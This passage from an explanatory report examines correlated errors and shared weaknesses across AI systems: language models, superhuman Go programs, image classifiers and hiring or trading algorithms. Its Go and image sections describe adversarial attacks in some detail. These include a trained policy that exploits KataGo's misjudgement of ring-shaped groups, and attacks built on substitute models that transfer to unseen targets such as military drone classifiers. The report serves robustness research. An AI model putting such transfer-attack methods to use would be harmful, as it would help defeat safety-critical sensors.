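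In *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blames dependence on a few large companies and calls for stronger antitrust law and rules that make competing services work together. Geer and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in 2003. Such rules could make it easier for a police department to keep a second email provider ready, but they would help an airline less, because it cannot switch to another air traffic control network when the FAA's goes down.

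## Language models that make the same mistakes

A police department with a second email provider can keep working when the first one fails. A second language model is a less certain safeguard, because it can be online and still give the same wrong answer as the first. Companies build their models separately, but the programmers in the 1986 experiment also worked separately, and their programs still failed on some of the same inputs.

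### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. The Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

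For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Helm's questions have four options, three of them wrong, so two models choosing among the wrong options at random would match one time in three. The actual average was 60 per cent. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and random choice among the wrong ones would give a match 12.7 per cent of the time. The average there was 42.3 per cent, and every pair matched more often than chance.

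Two models would sometimes choose the same wrong answer even if they had nothing in common, because test writers include wrong options that look right. Two people who did not know the answer would often choose the same one too. But shared errors matter whatever their cause, because comparing the two models' answers will not reveal them.

A few pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of Helm's questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer who paid for both models and compared their answers would have detected almost none of these shared errors.

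The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair added to its match rate, holding the others fixed. In the table, "more accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

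On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered far more than whether they came from the same company. The estimates imply that when two of the more accurate models, from different companies, both got a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time. For two average models from the same company, the figure would be about 62 per cent. More accurate models also shared more of their errors on the résumé task, where coming from the same company made no clear difference.

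The data cannot show why better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that the cause is the model convergence that Bengio and colleagues describe. Another possibility is that good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on hard questions. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may prefer the same ones. This would be the same explanation as Eckhardt and Lee's.

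Shared mistakes can become rarer even as the match rate rises. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 20 questions out of 100 and give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those, which makes 12 shared mistakes. If two newer models are both wrong on only 5 and match on 80 per cent of those, they share 4. The newer pair is safer, although a smaller proportion of its remaining errors will show up as disagreement.

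Developers often use one model to grade another, but a grader that relies on its own answers will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. The graders underrated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they got wrong themselves.

### A ceiling on what a group of models can do

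Besides voting, a developer can combine models with a router, which sends each question to the model predicted to do best, or a cascade, which tries a cheap model first, then a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that all three methods have the same limit, because each returns an answer that one of the combined models gave. The June 2026 study covered 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

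The limit follows from dividing the questions into two kinds. On a share β of them, every model is wrong. The system has only wrong answers to choose from, so it is wrong too. On the remaining share, 1 − β, at least one model is right, and the best possible system would always pick a right answer. Therefore

accuracy of the combined system ≤ 1 − β

Here β is the co-failure rate of the whole group. If the best single model is wrong on a share e of questions, perfect selection would improve on it by e − β. For example, if the best model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions and the co-failure rate is 4 per cent, no router, vote or cascade can raise accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. This limit does not apply to a system that can produce an answer none of its members gave, for example by averaging their forecasts.

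Developers usually report the correlation between pairs of models instead. For two models that is enough, because the formula for P(both fail) then gives the exact co-failure rate. For three or more, pairwise correlations do not determine the co-failure rate. Chen proves this with an example, illustrated below using four questions and groups of three models, A, B and C.

| Question | Models that are wrong in group 1 | Models that are wrong in group 2 |
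|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one. This matches what independence would give, so the correlation is zero for every pair. But the co-failure rate is zero in group 1 and 25 per cent in group 2. Finding the rate for a group of three or more therefore requires counting the questions that all of them fail.

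A low co-failure rate is not enough either. If the questions have only two possible answers, a majority vote in group 1 is right on one question in four, although its ceiling is 100 per cent. In group 2 the vote is right on three in four, which is its ceiling. To do better, group 1 would need a way to tell which model to trust on each question, which is hard to find. When Chen gave GPT-5 mini a summary of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it chose the same model every time.

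### Shared errors that came from the grading

In June, Chen reported that models often failed together on open-ended tasks, which require them to produce an answer rather than pick one from a list. None of the graduate-level science questions were answered wrongly by every model in multiple-choice form, but about one in eight were when the options were removed.

Chen's correction of September 2026, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), withdraws these findings.

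| Test | Questions every model failed, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500), 67 models | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 0 of 330 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard), 67 models | 13 of 298 (4.4%) | 0 |
| Competition programming, 18 models | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 0 |
| Science without options, 18 models | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 0 of 54 |
| Mixed multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 1 of 124 (0.8%) | 1 of 124 |

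Of the 17 questions on MATH-500, 16 had grading defects and one involved an answer that had been cut short. The answer key contained entries such as "x=5" and "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match to any model's response, right or wrong. Some of the programming problems accept several correct outputs, and once Chen used checkers that allowed for this, each problem was solved by at least one model. Most of the ten science questions made no sense without their answer options. Reviewers judged the one remaining question, on MMLU-Pro, ambiguous.

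The June figures for mathematics, code and free-response science therefore no longer hold. The science result still depends slightly on the marking standard. A panel of five models judged those answers by majority vote. If all five had to accept an answer, all the tested models would fail the same 4 of the 54 questions.

The audit also weakened the case for combining models. The best single model's score on MATH-500 rose from 83.6 to 98.8 per cent, so the most that perfect selection among the models' answers could add fell from 11.2 percentage points to 1.2. The larger potential gain had appeared mainly because the grader was marking right answers wrong.

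Even if a sample contains no question that all 67 models get wrong, the true rate of such questions may not be zero. At 95 per cent confidence, it could be as high as 0.9 per cent with 330 questions and about 5 per cent with 54. The test is also lenient, because a question doesn't count as a failure if even one of the 67 models gets it right. If a buyer uses only two or three of these models, they will all fail together at least as often as the full 67 do, and usually more often.

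Grading faults distort measurements of shared error much more than they distort ordinary scores. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions, independently, so that both are wrong on 1 per cent. If 5 per cent of the questions have a faulty key that rejects every answer, each model's measured error rate rises by about half, to 14.5 per cent, but the measured rate of joint failure rises to about 6 per cent, six times the true figure. The models' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.31, when the true correlation is zero. With ten such models, the true rate of joint failure would be one in ten billion, but the measured rate would still be 5 per cent.

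The June paper found that all 67 models failed together about 2.5 times as often as their pairwise correlations predicted, and that the gap grew as the group got larger. A blind spot common to all the models would produce that pattern, but so would a faulty answer key, because it marks correct answers wrong no matter how many models are added. The error was therefore easy to mistake for a discovery, and someone has to read the questions to tell the two explanations apart.

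Grading faults can hide shared errors. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, a 2026 study, reports an audit of automatic mathematics grading that flagged 164 answers as possibly right but marked wrong. Of these, 140 came from a DeepSeek model and 24 from a Qwen model. A fault that affects one model much more than another makes the two look more different than they are.

Kim and colleagues' results avoid the "x=5" problem because a multiple-choice answer is just a letter. But an answer key can be wrong. If two accurate models then both gave the true answer, the leaderboard would count this as a shared mistake. Weaker models would give the true answer less often, so wrong keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. They are unlikely to explain all of a 60 per cent match rate.

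### Correlated errors in forecasts

Forecasting largely avoids faulty answer keys, because events settle the questions. In the May 2026 study *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this figure. The study concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

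The study's error correlation of 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors move together. If two programs ignored the questions and picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The study compares its figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from other research. Calculating the human figure on the same 568 questions would have been a fairer test.

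The study has better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. They may have learned this bias from human writing, since human forecasters on Metaculus tended to overestimate on the same topics before ChatGPT's launch. However, the comparison covers only five topics.

The combined human forecast was still far more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model and 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. The comparison favours the people because they could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and some background. The study found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, but it had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

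### What a change of supplier buys

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* which models are worth adding to a forecasting team. They tried every permitted way of drawing five forecasts from five newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team combined two forecasts from a model that the researchers had further trained on forecasting questions with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

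The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, so either could largely replace the other, although they come from rival companies. Removing the specially trained model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, lowered the score by 0.6 points. Further training had made an OpenAI model more useful alongside GPT-5 than Google's model was. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same few questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

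*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models, from Alibaba, made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did. This contradicted the paper's hypothesis that a checker from a different model family would share fewer errors with the model it was checking. The largest improvement, 10 points, came from a set-up in which a small model checked larger ones. The experiment compared only six set-ups, but in those, the models' suppliers were a poor guide to how much their errors would differ.

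A buyer might instead choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with 38 models from 20 suppliers. They gave the models the same everyday prompts and compressed the replies like computer files. Two replies with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou used the space saved, corrected for length and choice of characters, to measure how alike two models were. Models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

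Diversity reduced errors slightly when groups of five models voted. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models. Tieman and Markou attribute the small gain partly to "little diversity to exploit". They suspect that developers use similar data and designs, and that some train their models on other models' outputs.

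Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In Chen's June study, votes among three models on MMLU-Pro were on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models did better than three answers from the best single model, but by only 2.7 points on average. Both results come from a multiple-choice test, and the audit did not change its co-failure count.

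A second supplier protects against a bankruptcy and also removes some shared errors, but in Kim and colleagues' data a change of company lowered the match rate by only 2 to 7 points. A buyer who needs a much larger reduction would gain more from a different kind of check, such as running a model's code or passing its proof to a formal proof checker.

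## Go programs with a shared weakness

The language models in those tests made their shared mistakes by accident, but an enemy looks for such mistakes and can then send a system only the inputs it handles badly. In the earlier example, where 2 per cent of inputs were hard, two programs built in the same way both failed on 0.32 per cent of ordinary inputs. An attacker who sent only hard inputs would make both fail 16 per cent of the time. If the programs used different methods, and different inputs were hard for each, sending the inputs that were hard for one would make both fail only 0.08 per cent of the time.

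Method diversity can help even more against an attacker than against accidents, if the second method does not share the first one's weakness. Researchers have studied shared weaknesses closely in programs that play the board game Go, the best of which are stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

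### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, the strongest public Go program when this research began, combines a neural network with search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then builds a tree of possible future positions, adding one at a time. When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

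average estimate for the move + α × (network's probability for the move) × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of positions the search has already explored from this point, n is the number of those that follow the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to look for the moves that are worst for KataGo. Each pass down the tree is called a visit, and KataGo tends to play the move with the most visits.

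KataGo learns by playing against itself (self-play). Training adjusts its network to imitate the moves that the search preferred and to predict who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is better than any human when its search makes more than about 128 visits per move.

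### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program to find positions in which KataGo loses. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's internal values. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

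Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending games too early. The researchers then added a hand-written rule restricting when KataGo could end a game, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this protected version. But when they repeated the training against the protected version, they got a new attacker with a different strategy. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far above the superhuman level. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

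The new attacker exploited KataGo's poor judgement of large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until just before it lost the group. The attacker otherwise played at a novice's level, ranking at about 17 kyu on a public Go server and losing to a novice on the research team.

More search helped only partly. At 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The researchers also gave it a billion visits on each of five positions from lost games where it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time. Extra search uses the same network to judge each position, so it does not add a different method.

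### The same weakness in other programs

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs from other developers. These win rates are low, but a novice would normally win no games. The attacker was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make.

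People had much more success with the strategy. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program then available on the public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage, and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

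The attacker's low win rates had therefore understated how much the programs had in common. Its exact way of playing transferred poorly, but the underlying strategy worked once a person adapted it. A buyer who tested Leela Zero only against the original attacker would have seen it win about 94 per cent of games and might have considered it a safe backup for KataGo.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions that arise in the attack. By May 2023 KataGo could beat the original attacker almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved version at 4,096 visits.

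Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version.

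| Version of the program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

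All the attackers in the table exploited ring-shaped groups, although the details varied. Training on attack positions also failed to prevent a new kind of mistake. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo by getting it to give away two stones needlessly.

The nine rounds of training made attacks harder. A new attacker, trained with about 5 per cent of the computing used for the defended program, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The final attacker from the nine rounds did much better at high visit counts, but took about five times as much computing to train. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

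The vision transformer was a test of Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns, a shortcut that fails on large groups. If that were the whole cause, the transformer should not have had the weakness. But the original attacker of KataGo, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. Further training raised the win rate to 78 per cent, even at 65,536 visits. The extra training took about 409 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker, so most of the work of attacking one architecture carried over to the other.

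The transformer was less advanced than KataGo. It was trained with less than 3 per cent of the computing power used for KataGo's 2022 version, and it needed about 32,768 visits per move to play as well as a top human. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

### A new architecture and a new method

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer changes the architecture, but the program still chooses its moves by the same method, a trained neural network combined with search. Tseng and colleagues also kept KataGo's style of training, but their transformer learned only from its own games, so it cannot have picked up the weakness from KataGo's data. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely explore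 positions that expose its mistakes.

Another experiment suggests that self-play is not the only cause of the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, then played each against Wang and colleagues' attacker from positions where a ring had begun to form. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of its games, although it had not learned from self-play. A possible explanation for both results is that such rings are rare in games between strong players, human or computer.

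The other network in that experiment mixed convolutional and transformer layers, and it lost only 24 per cent of its games. Architecture can therefore make a difference, but Ju and colleagues used an existing attacker instead of training a new one against their network. KataGo's results had also improved in 2023, until Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker.

KataGo has since changed its architecture, and in September 2026 the project reported that its public training run was going well with new transformer models. AI Sensei says in *Transformers are here* that the change made its game analysis significantly stronger at about the same speed. Stronger play doesn't show that the weakness is gone, since KataGo was already superhuman when Wang and colleagues beat it. Testing for the weakness would require training a new attacker. AI Sensei moved its servers to the new network within about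 a week, so any flaw in the network would have reached its customers quickly.

None of these experiments tested a program that plays at a superhuman level by a quite different method. Older programs are much weaker. GNU Go, which relies largely on hand-written knowledge, ranks at about 10 or 11 kyu. It might beat the attacker, which ranks several grades lower at 17 kyu, but ratings are a poor guide here because KataGo cannot beat the attacker despite being rated far higher than GNU Go.

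The best evidence for using a different method comes from human players. Amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo can beat the attacker, because they see that the ring is in danger. A much weaker second method can therefore catch an error that the stronger one misses. But it is hard to know when to trust the weaker method, because an amateur checking KataGo's moves would object to many good ones, and KataGo's own confidence does not drop until it is too late.

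The hand-written rule that stopped the first attacker is another way to combine methods. It used an exact calculation of which territory was safe, and it removed one weakness completely. But it covered only the decision to end the game, and in some positions where passing was the best choice, it forced KataGo to make a losing move instead.

In simpler games, an exact method can check every move. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a study of the board game Awari in which John Romein and Henri Bal used a database of perfect play to check two leading programs. The programs chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases, though people had thought them almost perfect. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for such a database. Tseng and colleagues instead suggest other training methods, including ones that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Some programs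 trained with those methods still use neural networks, so they would differ from KataGo mainly in how they learn.

### Image classifiers and military sensors

Adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a model, also transfer between image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. Classifiers trained on similar pictures rely on similar visual patterns, including some that people do not notice, so a change that disrupts those patterns can affect all of the classifiers. An attacker does not need access to the target to design an attack, and can instead develop it on a substitute trained on similar data before using it on the target.

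Recent work suggests that transformers are no safer from attacks that transfer between models. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, attacks designed on one transformer succeeded against others 91 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 82 per cent for convolutional networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that transferred attacks could cut a convolutional network's accuracy to 9 per cent. It also reports that attacks transferred better when they were designed on models hardened by training on attacks, even if the target had a different architecture. A laboratory that publishes a hardened model may therefore make other people's models easier to attack.

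Armed forces face the risk that an enemy could prepare an attack in private. An enemy who cannot inspect a drone's software could still train substitute models on photographs of the same kinds of vehicle and test thousands of paint patterns against them. One successful pattern might then fool several drones in the same battle, even if they came from different manufacturers.

The evidence for this is mostly civilian. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) studied identifying types of radio signal, a task closer to military sensing. Attacks designed on two substitute networks also worked against a defended one. But all three were transformers that differed in size and layout, so the experiment did not test a different method. Attacks are also harder in the field than on a computer, because distance, weather and viewing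 angle can spoil a carefully designed pattern.

Hardening each classifier separately is unlikely to be enough. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such defences, argues that they usually address particular attacks and offer little resistance to others, as happened with KataGo. A radar that measures an aircraft's speed gives a different kind of protection, because paint does not change speed. The enemy could still fly a drone at the speed of a harmless aircraft, so a realistic test would let the attacker train against the camera and the radar together.

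## Hiring and trading when everyone uses similar models

In a market, a shared model can leave its users worse off even when it works as designed. The users compete for the same workers or trade the same assets, so each one's decision changes what is left for the others. A shared weakness in a classifier, by contrast, does harm when an accident or an attacker triggers it.

### Two employers and one algorithm

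*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two staffs make mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

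If both firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If its own staff had ranked the candidates, their favourite would often have been someone other than the algorithm's first choice, and would still be available. Under many assumptions about ranking errors, the top candidate in an independent, equally accurate ranking is better on average than the second candidate in the original ranking. An algorithm that is only slightly more accurate than the staff may therefore not make up for the loss of an independent ranking.

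A small example shows how this can hurt both firms. Suppose three candidates are worth 75, 50 and 25. In the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the staff and about 2.17 for the algorithm, the staff rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

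| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56.9 | 55.9 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 55.9 each, although they would have got 56.0 each by relying on their staff. This happens because neither firm considers the other's loss. When the second firm switches to the algorithm, it gains 0.2 but the first firm loses 1.0. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because all the drivers choose it.

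In the example, the average hire is worth 56.3 if one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its staff, which is more than if both use the algorithm or both use their staff.

The losses in such examples are usually small. In one that Kleinberg and Raghavan computed, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss was about 4 per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when any number of firms choose freely among any number of sources of advice, the people they hire are together worth, on average, at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes that each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. The loss can be larger if the sources are systematically biased.

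Sharing a ranking algorithm does not always do harm. For some patterns of error it makes no difference, and for others a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the staff, both firms should use it. Baek, Bastani and Chen found in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that the overall result improves greatly when firms with a shared ranking take account of their rivals' choices instead of all pursuing the same top candidates.

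### Who gets left out

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers of shared algorithms. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, addresses the common fear that someone rejected by one firm's algorithm will be unable to find work anywhere.

If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm does not leave more people out of work. The first firm hires the top candidate, so the next firm has to go further down the same list. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one can change which ten. Using different algorithms does not guarantee a job for someone they all rate highly. If 90 firms each have one job and each firm's algorithm ranks a different person first, a candidate ranked second by all of them will still be out of work.

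A shared algorithm that is biased against a group could shut out all its members, while one without that bias could protect them everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan therefore find no general reason to expect groups to be excluded more with a shared algorithm than without one, or the reverse. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm makes the decisions.

The argument about numbers depends on the jobs being limited and on each person taking only one. It fails where each decision-maker can accept or reject any number of cases, as in many security decisions. If ten ports use the same scanning software, a hidden weapon that gets past one scanner can get past all ten, and no quota ensures that some port will stop it. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about film awards, which can all go to the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice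 to later research.

### One system built from many

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a set of different algorithms carries more information than a single one. They simulated a job market with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three arrangements: all firms shared one estimate, each firm had its own, or all firms used the average of all the firms' estimates.

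The firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used a single shared estimate. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. With 25 firms, it cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1. Firms with separate estimates have the same information between them, but each hires using only its own part.

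Variety also helps people discover options they would otherwise overlook. Suppose everyone chooses whichever of two products has the better record so far. If they all share one record, a few unlucky early results can put everyone off the better product for good, and nobody will discover the mistake. Several groups with separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely to leave people wrong about which product is better. However, pooling what the separate groups knew at the start removed most of this disadvantage. In a simulation of repeated hiring, firms with pooled information hired better people than firms with separate information, and learned about as much.

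These simulations assume that the separate estimates have independent errors. Language models share many of their errors, so averaging their estimates would help less. *Monoculture Robust Learning* mathematically examines a similar problem with training several models on the same data. If a mistake comes from random choices during training, a developer can often avoid a shared failure by training more models with different random choices. Training more models does not help if the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a qualified but unusual group. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's members. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent.

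Hedden and Raghavan also concede that the cost of building every component may defeat the purpose of having one system.

A more serious objection for infrastructure is that the combined system is itself a single point of failure. Suppose a country's power companies have five forecasting models, and one program averages their results for every control room. If that program is down for one hour in a thousand, the control rooms lose their forecasts at least that often, however many models feed into it. A faulty update to the program would reach all its users at once, as CrowdStrike's did. An attacker could alter the average without tampering with any of the five models.

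An employer whose ranking software fails can wait until the next day to hire, but a control room has to keep supply and demand in balance. The companies could reduce the risk by keeping one of the five models ready to run on separate equipment in each control room. They could then use the more accurate average on normal days and have a fallback if it failed, but they would have to pay for both and keep testing the fallback.

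### Why more traders may not cancel out each other's mistakes

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two rankings are either identical or independent. The outputs of different language models fall somewhere in between, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in a financial market. It divides each trader's order into two parts. One part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its current price, so it pushes the price towards the true value. The residual is the rest of the order, such as a reaction to a recent price trend or a news story.

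If the traders' residuals are unrelated, one trader's excessive buying tends to offset another's excessive selling. Let N be the number of traders, σ² the variance of each trader's residual, and ρ the average correlation between two traders' residuals. The variance of the average residual is then

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This follows from the usual rule for the variance of an average, which adds N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides the total by N². As the number of traders grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same, so adding traders cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

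Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table applies those figures to groups of different sizes.

| Number of traders | Variance at the measured correlation | Variance if traders were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

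Eight traders remove nearly half of the variance, and another 92 remove very little more.

The measurements came from a test in which seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, market volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then estimated how each model usually responded to the price gap, subtracted that response, and calculated how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

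Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, whether the researchers measured capability with the MMLU-Pro test or a ranking based on users' votes. Having the same supplier made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more suppliers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

The evidence about suppliers is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers list eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A panel of seven drawn from that list contains only three pairs from the same company, too few to detect a modest effect. Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find that models from the same company shared more errors. The panel's 21 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability may be less certain than the statistics imply.

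Residuals can be correlated without the models sharing a mistake. If an analyst publishes a sound warning and two models both sell, their residuals will move together because both have reacted sensibly. A higher correlation also does not always raise the floor. Better models may also have smaller residuals, and the floor rises only if the correlation grows by more than the variance shrinks.

### A simulated market with true and false information

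Ross and colleagues next simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were language models, which saw an imperfect estimate of the true value. The others bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders wanted to buy more than they wanted to sell, and fell when they wanted to sell more. Each market used only one language model, either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, or a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

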